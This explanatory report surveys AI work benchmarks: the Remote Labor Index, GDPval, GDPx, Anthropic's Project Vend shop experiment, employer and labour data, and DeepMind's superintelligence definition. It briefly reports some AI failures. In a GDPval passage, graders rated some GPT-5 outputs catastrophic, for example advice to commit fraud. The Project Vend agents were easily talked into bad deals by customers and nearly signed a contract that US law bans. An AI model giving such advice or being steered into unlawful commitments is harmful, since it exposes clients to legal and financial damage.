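4. Three human evaluators each compare the files with the brief and with the freelancer's files. They have about 20 minutes.
5. Each evaluator gives a 1 if a reasonable client would reject the work, a 2 if it is acceptable and as good as the freelancer's, and a 3 if it is better. The majority decides, and both 2 and 3 count as success.

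If the freelancer's plans contain small mistakes, the evaluators have to forgive similar ones in the AI's plans. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed marking schemes, but work could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares three models' work on this apartment. Fable 5 drew the most accurate floor plan and built the most detailed 3D model, but the Center thought a client would still not accept the work. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures, so a client could not have used it to try different tiles.

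### The scores so far

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the scores up to July 2026. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reported the top five from the 10 November leaderboard in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Every score corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240.

| System | When | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
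| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July | 15.8% | 38 |
| Google's Gemini Argon | by November | 17.1% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | by November | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | by November | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by November | 41.3% | 99 |

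Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects when access to the model was restricted. A score of 16.1 percent on 218 projects implies 35 successes, which would be 14.6 percent of all 240 if it had failed the rest. The Center later published a score of 15.8 percent, or 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 must have succeeded on three of the remaining 22.

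Opus 5.5 is ahead of Astra by one project, which is too small a difference to show that it is better. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects is far too large to be luck, though with only 240 projects its score has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The scores also reflect better set-ups. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had an hour per project and little relevant software, and suspect that this held them back. Those models used an average of just $2.34 of computing per project. The testers then allowed much more time and installed more programs, but the next model, Opus 4.5, still scored only 3.75 percent. They later added the critic but left the older models' scores unchanged, so we can't tell how much of the rise since February came from the models alone. It is also unclear why Fable 5.2 did so much better than Fable 5.1.

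### Does the score double every three months?

When the Center announced the November result, it wrote that the score was doubling every three months. This is about right over the whole period. The score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent, just over four doublings, in a little more than twelve months.

The growth was uneven, though. The score hadn't doubled by February, and then it almost quadrupled by July. The latest doubling also depends on one model, Fable 5.2. Without it, the best score would be 21.3 percent, and the average doubling time would be four months.

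A percentage can't keep doubling, as Welingelichte Kringen points out. One more doubling would bring the score to 82.6 percent, and the next would bring it to 165 percent. At the Center's pace, the score would pass 100 percent in early March 2027.

Forecasters often avoid this problem by extrapolating the odds of success, which have no upper limit:

odds = success rate ÷ (1 − success rate)

The best system's odds rose from 0.026 to 0.70, doubling about every 2.6 months. If that continued, the score would reach about 61 percent after another three months, 78 percent after six and 95 percent after a year. It would still rise fast, but by less in each three-month period than in the one before.

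Even this curve holds only if the remaining projects are no harder than the trend implies. These are the 141 projects that the best model, Fable 5.2, failed, and some may need an ability that improves slowly, such as checking how a game plays in real time.

### Kinds of work and kinds of failure

In 2025, AI systems did best with sound, images and text. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and combined voice-overs with music. They also made logos and advertisements, wrote reports and retrieved data from the web. Manus produced two acceptable Halloween adverts for a recipe business, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 built an interactive map of the World Happiness Report.

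These examples come from few successes, as the six systems that Mazeika and colleagues tested together produced about 25 acceptable results in more than 1,400 attempts. Scale Labs' leaderboard doesn't give separate scores for each kind of work, so it isn't known how many of Fable 5.2's 99 successes were in architecture or 3D modelling.

Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the faults that evaluators had described in roughly 400 evaluations. Some of the work had more than one:

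- 45.6 percent was of poor quality, for example drawings made of simple shapes or robotic voice-overs.
- 35.7 percent was incomplete. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.
- 17.6 percent had corrupt, empty or unusable files.
- 14.8 percent was inconsistent, such as a house that looked different from each side.

Projects with many files are especially difficult because the files have to be consistent with each other. A sound effect is a single file, but the apartment project needs more than 25, and the bathroom has to be the same size in the plan, the model and every picture. If a machine got each file right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get 25 files all right less than half the time.

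Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the machines' inability to check their own work, particularly in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out. This may be why the Center found the critic so helpful.

By July the faults were less obvious. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's version looked much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the small claws holding the stone were crude. In an animated advert for a tree-care company, the newer models moved the pictures more smoothly and matched them better to the voice-over. The Center still rated neither of Fable 5's attempts as finished work.

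A project's length was a poor guide to its difficulty for AI models. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, which is largely true of programming. In the RLI, the success rates of the models that the Center examined stayed flat or rose slightly as the freelancer's hours increased. A model may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional can transcribe quickly, but it may finish a day's worth of digital art in minutes. A statement such as "AI can now do 12-hour jobs" therefore has little meaning across freelance work.

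### How reliable are the evaluators?

The evaluators gave the same verdict 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work they judged was bad. Two people who each passed a random 3 percent of projects would also agree about 94 percent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). An agreement figure for Fable 5.2's work would be much more informative, because at its pass rate of 41 percent, random verdicts would match only about 52 percent of the time.

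There are better reasons to trust the low scores of 2025. The team rechecked every success, and two members reviewed 50 randomly chosen projects and found no good work that evaluators had wrongly failed. Most of the faults were obvious, and evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average.

Evaluators may need more time to judge better work. They can tell within minutes that a video is too short, but may not notice that a door in a floor plan is ten centimetres too narrow, which a builder would discover later at the client's expense. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as the machines improved, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Evaluators could also be biased against the AI, because they know which work it produced and have learned to look for its typical mistakes.

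The index also doesn't measure how well a second freelancer would do on the same projects. The reference for each project is work that a reasonable client would accept, and in most cases a client had already paid for it. Another competent professional, given the same brief and no chance to ask questions, would presumably fail some of the time. If such people averaged 80 percent, the human level would be 80 percent rather than 100, and Fable 5.2 would be about halfway there. Hiring a second freelancer for just fifty of the projects would cost about $32,000 at the mean price and make all the scores easier to interpret.

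Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the machine's. The Center adjusted the judge's pass mark until it matched the evaluators on four earlier models, which had succeeded 3.3 percent of the time. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
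|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but rated the new ones two to three times as high as it should have. The Center says this is because a judge has to operate professional software, which is one of the things AI agents are worst at. A judge that looks at GPT-5.5's bathroom picture but never opens the 3D file will overrate the work. The calibration probably contributed too. Its four models, with a success rate of 3.3 percent, had only about 32 successes, and a pass mark that separates those from obviously bad work may be too low for work with subtler flaws.

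### What 41 percent implies about remote work

The simplest reading of the score is that Fable 5.2 could do 41 percent of remote work. But the 240 projects are not a random sample of remote work, or even of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out whole categories, for reasons that pull the score in different directions:

| Left out | Why | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, customer service | The work requires talking to clients | Raises it |
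| Project management | The work requires a team | Raises it |
| Open-ended contracts | There is no single finished product | Raises it |
| Blog posts, advertising copy | AI could already do many of them | Lowers it |
| Desktop and mobile apps | Evaluators can't run them in the web viewer | Lowers it |

The effects in the last column are guesses based on how AI does elsewhere. The score at launch was only 2.5 percent partly because the team had removed work that AI already did well, such as writing. Jobs on Upwork also involve more software work than the index does, and AI is good at software.

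On the other hand, most remote workers are not freelancers with a clear brief. An employed accountant has to know how her company does things, ask colleagues for missing figures and deal with a letter about a tax return she filed eight months ago. Nothing in the index resembles that, even though its longest project took 450 hours, or about eleven weeks of full-time work. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would change how people work, with more delegating and checking, but would not mean that machines could take over entire jobs. An early test of Fable 5.2 supports them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none of them met the standard that the organisation expects of an employee. (OpenAI's GDPval tests shorter office tasks, on which models have scored much higher.)

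The share of projects completed can also differ from the share of money earned. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects in 2025, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 percent. If Fable 5.2 also does better on cheaper projects, it would earn less than 41 percent of the money.

A client doesn't know in advance which projects the machine will get right. Suppose someone with a $200 project tries the machine first and hires a freelancer if it fails. With a 41.3 percent chance of success, this saves an average of $83 on the freelancer's fee, so it is worthwhile only if computing and checking cost less than that in total. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, a limit chosen so that most projects wouldn't reach it. At $150 for every project, the 38 successes would have cost about $950 each, well above the mean price of a project. The actual cost must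 have been lower, but the machine is not necessarily cheaper for small jobs.

The Center's measure of savings, "autoflation", uses the lower of the freelancer's price and the cost of any machine that succeeded. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which made little difference when an attempt cost $2.34.

In its November announcement, the Center went further and suggested that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The index alone can't support that, since even Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system with a perfect score might do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. But they also give a reason to expect that such a system could learn other work. When calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people could learn jobs that calculators couldn't do. A machine that could do all 240 projects without having trained on them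 would need skills general enough to learn the next job as well. This argument is reasonable for a system that scores close to 100 percent, but weaker for one that fails 141 projects, because the skills it lacks may be the ones that other jobs require.

A perfect score would mean matching one freelancer per project, at about $22 an hour, which would not amount to superintelligence even though no single freelancer could do all 240. The automation rate also doesn't distinguish work slightly better than the freelancer's from work that is vastly better. Mazeika and colleagues have a second measure without this ceiling, an Elo rating like those used in chess, based on evaluators' comparisons of pairs of results. The freelancers' rating is fixed at 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means that evaluators prefer one side's work ten times as often as the other's. The best system of 2025 was rated 509.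 A machine rated 1,400 would be far better than the freelancers at this work, and the evaluators would need to be good enough to recognise it.

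## From office tasks to whole jobs: GDPval and evidence from employers

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations. In almost half of the comparisons, graders thought the best model's work was at least as good as an experienced professional's. A month later, the best score on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) was only 2.5 percent. These results are compatible because the two benchmarks use different tasks and grading methods, and neither measures a whole job.

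### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they chose the occupations:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product, including government and retail trade.
2. They had a language model sort each occupation's tasks, as the US Department of Labor lists them, into digital and non-digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, with more weight on the important and frequent ones.
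3. In each sector they kept the five or so qualifying occupations with the highest total wages.

People in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. The 60 percent rule let in social workers, concierges and police supervisors, so a high score for an occupation may cover only its desk work.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some files to work from, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and based its results on them. Half of these 220 take a professional five hours or less.

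Another professional from the same occupation sees the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranks the products. Each comparison takes over an hour. Each model attempts each task three times and three people grade each attempt, so each model gets nine verdicts per task. The blinding wasn't perfect, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

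The main score is the *win or tie rate*, the share of comparisons in which the grader thinks the model's product is at least as good as the human's. Suppose a model wins 35 comparisons out of 100, ties 15 and loses 50. Its win or tie rate is 50 percent, but the professionals' rate is 65 percent. With 15 ties, the two sides would be level at 57.5 percent each. A score of 50 percent is therefore a little below parity unless there are no ties.

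### From 47.6 percent to about 74

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in 2025 with 47.6 percent. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 38.8 percent for GPT-5 and 12.4 percent for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI later published updated results in which several models passed 50 percent and the best reached about 74 percent.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this test than its predecessor. That gain doesn't show how often either model matched a person, and outsiders can't check the result.

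Work that lost a comparison could still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. The professionals rated about half of them acceptable but weaker than the human's work, and about 3 percent catastrophic, for example a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If the sample was typical, GPT-5 made a catastrophic mistake on about one task in 55, or about once every eleven weeks for someone who gave it one task every working day.

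### Why the scores are so much higher than for freelance projects

A GDPval request contains nearly all the information the model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the context.

The research firm SemiAnalysis made this a main criticism of GDPval and built a test in which the model has to find the information it needs. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model completed only 12 percent of the test's tasks, which come from eleven valuable fields such as chip design and law. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a mock deal in which a fund buys about 62 percent of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in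 finance and law. However, SemiAnalysis chose unusually demanding work, so its 12 percent is no more typical of office jobs than GDPval's 74 percent.

Missing context can't be the whole explanation for the RLI's low scores, since its projects also come with a written brief. Length probably matters too. The median RLI project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, more than twice as long as the median GDPval task. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Most GDPval tasks also ask for a single file, so models have less to keep consistent. Office work also involves a lot of the kind of writing that the RLI left out.

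A GDPval task ends when the model delivers its first version. The model can't revise its work in response to feedback, which puts it at a disadvantage, but it also never has to handle a client's change of mind or a misreading of its own that surfaces months later. The original RLI had the same limitation.

GDPval's graders also have an easier task than RLI's evaluators, who must decide not only which product is better but whether a reasonable client would accept the work. On GDPval, a model can beat a careless professional with work that nobody should use. Appearance may also strongly affect the grades. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and layout and GPT-5 for accuracy. Claude scored almost nine points higher, though a client might have preferred the more accurate work.

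### The cost of checking

GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professionals, who took an average of 404 minutes per task. But a professional needed 109 minutes to check each piece of its work. Suppose she then did the task herself whenever GPT-5's version was worse than a human's, which happened 61 percent of the time. Her average time per task would be:

4.5 (GPT-5) + 109 (checking) + 0.61 × 404 (doing it herself) = 360 minutes

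That makes her only 1.12 times as fast as without GPT-5. With GPT-4o, she would have been slower than working alone. Even a model whose work was always good enough would make her no more than 3.6 times as fast if she still spent 109 minutes checking it.

In some ways these calculations understate how much the model helps, because the professional could correct a weak draft instead of starting again, and with practice she would probably check faster. But they leave out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that she misses.

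### What a job has that a task doesn't

An accountant rarely gets requests as complete as the ones in GDPval. Much of her work is finding out what needs doing, such as noticing that a client has grown enough to need a different tax registration. She knows that this client's bookkeeper enters refunds twice, although nobody has written it down. She has to get figures from a warehouse manager who ignores emails. If a tax return is wrong, she has to answer for it and may lose her licence. After a few months she stops making the mistakes she made in her first week.

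Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend heavily on such tacit knowledge, on communication between people or on a company's own software. OpenAI's later tests don't cover these tasks. On a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent correctly on all five attempts, according to an OpenAI figure reported by IBTimes UK. An accountant signing off the answers would still need to know which questions were in the other 37.5 percent.

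Some of these obstacles might disappear without any improvement in the models. A company could write down what its staff know and give the model access to its email, and an insurer could cover the model's mistakes. But somebody has to do that work first, and it is different in every company.

### Why 80 percent of a job is so different from all of it

Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week, and a machine takes over 32 of them at no cost in time. The other eight hours still need her. She can now get through a week's work in a day, so her output can rise at most fivefold:

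maximum output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of hours the machine does)

| Share of hours the machine does | Maximum output per person | People needed for the work of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 50 |
| 80% | 5 times | 20 |
| 95% | 20 times | 5 |
| 100% | No limit from human time | 0 |

Fred Brooks made the same argument about programming tools. Checking the machine's work lowers the limit further. GDPval's graders needed 27 percent of the time the work itself took. If she checks the machine's 32 hours of work at that rate, she adds nearly nine hours to her eight, and her output rises only 2.4-fold.

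The person in this example is still needed, but some of her colleagues may not be. A firm of 100 accountants would need only 20 if clients wanted no more accounting than before, but all 100 if lower prices led clients to buy five times as much. The outcome depends on demand, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

To replace a worker entirely, machines must learn to do the last 20 percent of the work too, or companies must reorganise so that nobody has to do it. An accounting firm might stop phoning the warehouse manager and take the figures straight from his stock system. Once none of the work needs a person, the firm's output no longer depends on how many accountants it can hire, because it could run a thousand copies of the machine overnight. Going from 80 to 100 percent therefore matters far more than going from 60 to 80, and tests such as GDPval probably leave out the work that makes up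 the last 20 percent.

### Agents that hold a role for weeks

Few tests give an agent a job that continues after it hands in its first piece of work. In an experiment called Project Vend, in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people filled the shelves. It was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and it did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

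Anthropic described a second phase that December, with newer models, better cost-tracking tools, and shops in more than one city. The weekly losses had mostly stopped, but the agents were still easy to mislead. One was ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that US law bans onion futures.

A single request to price a soft drink would probably not have exposed these faults, because the agent got into trouble by being agreeable to one customer after another. The setting was also unusually difficult, because many of the customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed tricking the agent. The models used in the first phase are now well over a year old, and those in the second are about a year old, so the results don't establish what agents of late 2026 could do. Running a small shop is also much simpler than running an accounting firm.

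### What employers report

*Work at the Frontier*, a joint study published by OpenAI and Upwork in November 2026, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and longer hours. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than for other projects in the same line of work and month. Advertised hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days.

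AI projects thus seem bigger but not much better paid by the hour. Upwork (2026) had earlier reported that freelancers who do AI work earn 34 percent more per hour than those who don't. Much of the difference between 34 and 1.5 percent probably comes from the kinds of work involved, since a programmer is more likely than a typist to use AI and also charges more. The 34 percent figure is also based on actual earnings, while the 1.5 percent figure is based on advertised rates.

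Neither figure shows whether AI is replacing freelancers. If clients now use a chatbot for small jobs, those jobs disappear from Upwork and the average remaining project gets bigger. The price data also stop in April 2026, months before the best RLI score passed 40 percent.

Larger companies are adopting agents quickly but report less effect on profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom, who advises Upwork, says that most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives had seen little measurable impact.

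For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the company's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, only two of the businesses had eliminated a role entirely and put someone out of work, but about two-thirds had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Nine had cut contractors, and ten had hired more staff because of AI. The most valuable uses almost always required the business to change its processes or roles, as one would expect if the remaining hours of a job are the obstacle.

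Anthropic sells Claude, and TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* points out that the sample did not include companies that had given up on Claude. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how AI changes a business when it works than of how often it works.

### Young workers, wages and unemployment

If companies hire less without firing anyone, newcomers should be affected first. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found something like this in the August 2026 update of their *Canaries* study. They found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Junior staff often do well-specified tasks like those in GDPval, while senior staff decide what needs doing. Higher interest rates or an earlier hiring boom in technology could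 also explain part of the gap.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations and detected no effect on employment, but found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent after 2023 in the occupations where people use AI most. The employment result is compatible with a 19 percent fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25. If they make up 8 percent of an occupation, that fall reduces its total employment by only 1.5 percent, which is easy to miss.

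The wage result is harder to attribute to AI. The effect was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers. Edlich and Slok found no effect among top earners, many of whom do the kind of work GDPval tests. Low earners' pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be the end of that surge.

AI has had little visible effect on employment across the whole economy. In *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, Garicano points out that the US unemployment rate is 4.1 percent, half a point higher than when ChatGPT came out.

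### Does adoption lag, or do benchmarks overstate?

Companies' slow adoption of AI may explain the contrast between test scores and employment figures. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures cited in August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. AI can't have much effect on national statistics while nearly four-fifths of firms don't use it. Existing customers are also using AI more. OpenAI found that weekly requests to its most advanced models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, Newsroom America reports.

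The models have changed faster than researchers can study them. In June, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the RLI, said agents were capable of "augmentation, but not automation as of now" (quoted in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*). The best RLI score has since risen almost tenfold, and no employment statistics yet cover a full year with systems that good.

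The rival explanation is that the scores exaggerate what AI agents can do in a real job. McKinsey's figures fit this explanation. If agents worked as well in companies as on benchmarks, one might expect the share of firms reporting higher profits to rise as more firms scaled up their use of agents. But competition may have forced firms to pass the gains on to customers, and reorganising a company costs money before it saves any.

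Anthropic itself is a useful case, because slow adoption can hardly be the problem there. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the agents its employees directed were working six hours for every hour that the employees did. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* lists how much output per person grew between December 2025 and May 2026:

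| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code changes per engineer | 5.1 times |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1 times |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7 times |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 times |

These are large gains for five months, but each covers a single activity rather than a whole job, and a growing company would close more deals anyway. They also look more like the fivefold example than like workers being replaced. Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic is still hiring, but the share of juniors among its new technical staff fell from 27 to 9 percent.

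Slow adoption therefore seems to be the main reason national figures have barely moved, but it can't explain why a company with early access to the best models still needs so many people. The more likely reason is that GDPval measures tasks, but people read its scores as if they measured jobs. Jobs may also be changing in ways that employment figures miss. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) suggests that people who use AI for tasks outside their occupation may end up with broader jobs under the same titles.

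### What "matches humans across white-collar work" would require

Anyone who claims that a machine matches humans across white-collar work has to specify the occupations, the workers it is compared with, how long it does the job and how much help it gets. GDPval specifies only some of these conditions.

| Choice | GDPval | A test of whole jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 44, mostly the desk tasks | The same 44, minus those that require physical presence |
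| Human comparison | One experienced professional per task | A named percentile of people in the occupation, such as the 50th or the 90th |
| Duration | Half the tasks take five hours or less | At least six months, including a busy period such as the end of the tax year |
| Supervision | The request contains the context | A manager's normal hours, with any extra help counted as a cost |
| Verdict | Another professional's preference | Accepted work, missed deadlines, complaints and the cost of mistakes |

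Employers could place the machine and ten people in equivalent posts in each occupation, with the same accounts and the same induction. If six months' pay averages $50,000, the people would cost $22 million across all 44 occupations, though their work would be worth much of that to the employers. Ten people are enough for a rough comparison with the median worker, but to compare the machine with the 90th percentile, employers would have to pick people whose records already put them near the top.

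Evaluators should report how many occupations the machine passed in, because an average could hide complete failure in a few of them. They should also report how many hours managers spent supervising the machine. If a human accountant needs one hour of supervision a week and the machine needs ten, the machine has not yet taken over the accountant's job, even if it prepares better tax returns.

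## A bar set by whole research fields: Google DeepMind's definition and its rivals

Google DeepMind has proposed comparing a machine with an entire research field, whereas a test of whole jobs compares it with individual workers. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most mental tasks. They reserve the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The system must do this across virtually all domains of human activity, and in about a tenth of the time or less.

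### What each clause requires

The definition excludes systems that beat people in only one domain, such as AlphaGo (DeepMind's first champion Go program) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins).

The human group is so large because one AI system can run as millions of copies at once. It is hard to say whether those copies are one worker or many, and Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by making the human side an organisation too. With tens of thousands of people, the group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. But it spends ten years on one question, while a real field spreads its effort over thousands, so the group would be a stronger opponent than most real fields.

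The definition compares the machine with the best result people could achieve, whether alone or in a group of the ideal size. It allows for both because more people don't always do better work. Ten thousand novelists, for example, would probably not write a better novel than the best of them would alone. The machine therefore has to beat the best living writer at writing a novel, and a whole research field at developing a new vaccine.

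The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a limit, the experts could first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem, so no machine could ever beat them. Genewein and colleagues think ten years would be too short to build one starting from 2010 technology. They are probably right, but the experts could still build useful AI in that time, since the real field had produced GPT-3 by 2020.

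The date may also give the machine an unfair advantage. A system from late 2026 has been trained on sixteen years of science that the experts lack. If the problem were to find a cheap way to edit genes, the machine could describe CRISPR, which biologists turned into a gene-editing tool in 2012. A fair test would need either problems that are still unsolved or a machine trained on nothing later than 2010.

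Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a test of the second kind. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2025 he asked whether an AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s, and answered that it clearly could not. This test is much easier to mark, because physicists know what the answer looks like. But passing it would only show that a machine could match one physicist, which falls short of outperforming a whole field.

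Meeting the speed requirement means finishing in one year instead of ten, which may be impossible on some tasks, however intelligent the machine is. If a trial has to follow patients for five years after treatment, a machine can finish early only by finding a way to do without the trial. On other tasks, such as the invented tax returns, people already make so few mistakes that speed is almost the only way to beat them. "Virtually all" presumably allows some exceptions, but Genewein and colleagues don't say how many.

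This bar is higher than those set by older definitions. A machine that far surpassed every individual at every mental task would meet Good's definition, but an organised research field could still outperform it. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that only equalled human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they place it between AGI and ASI.

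### The alternative: human obsolescence

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. A well-run group could always ignore the machine and do the work itself, so a machine that the group can't improve on must be at least as good as the group.

Chess shows how this differs from beating people. For some years after a computer beat the world champion, a strong player working with a program could still beat the program alone. Eventually, the human partner no longer helped.

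The same could happen in other domains, which is one reason Genewein and colleagues rejected the definition. If AI greatly extends what people can do, they may still add something to a system that overtook them long ago, so this bar may be considerably higher than the first. They also rejected the definition because its name is easy to misunderstand. Even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, somebody would still have to use the system to produce things people find worthwhile.

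Human obsolescence has the practical advantage that testing it requires no hypothetical experts from 2010. A company could give some projects to the machine alone and similar ones to the machine with a team of people, then compare the results. This would take weeks rather than ten years, though it would settle the question for only one kind of work.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Both definitions compare machines with people. The theory behind them doesn't mention people at all. Legg and Hutter, who also worked on the DeepMind report, proposed a formal measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

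Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A maze, a game of chess and a job could all be environments.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, provided the total reward in each is limited.
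- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, here on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains why the environments need different weights. There are infinitely many of them, with no limit on their complexity, so they can't all count equally. Giving simple ones more weight also encourages agents to try simple explanations first.

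Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 10 and 100 bits. The first has a weight of 1/8, the second 1/1,024, and the third almost zero. An agent that earns a reward of 0.9 in the first and nothing in the others scores 0.9 ÷ 8, or 0.1125. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first and a perfect 1 in the other two scores only about 0.101. The first agent therefore counts as more intelligent, although it earns nothing in two of the three environments.

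*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes this objection to the full measure. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. The paper also objects that the score depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure a program's length. Changing the language can lengthen or shorten the program for a particular environment, and a difference of 20 bits changes that environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Genewein and colleagues concede that this may matter in practice.

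Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It works as follows:

1. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world, and starts by giving simpler ones more probability.
2. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted them well and lowers that of the others.
3. It looks ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the environments that remain possible.

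AIXI explores without being told to, because learning how the world works often brings more reward later. No agent has a higher average reward over all environments with these weights, though a program built only for chess might beat AIXI at chess.

Nobody can compute either the measure or AIXI. Finding K(μ) requires knowing which short programs simulate μ, but some programs run for ever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. The measure also adds up results from infinitely many environments. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* suggests estimating it by testing an agent on a large sample of simulated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports that the measure ranks simple adaptive agents sensibly, but calls it a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real-world agents directly.

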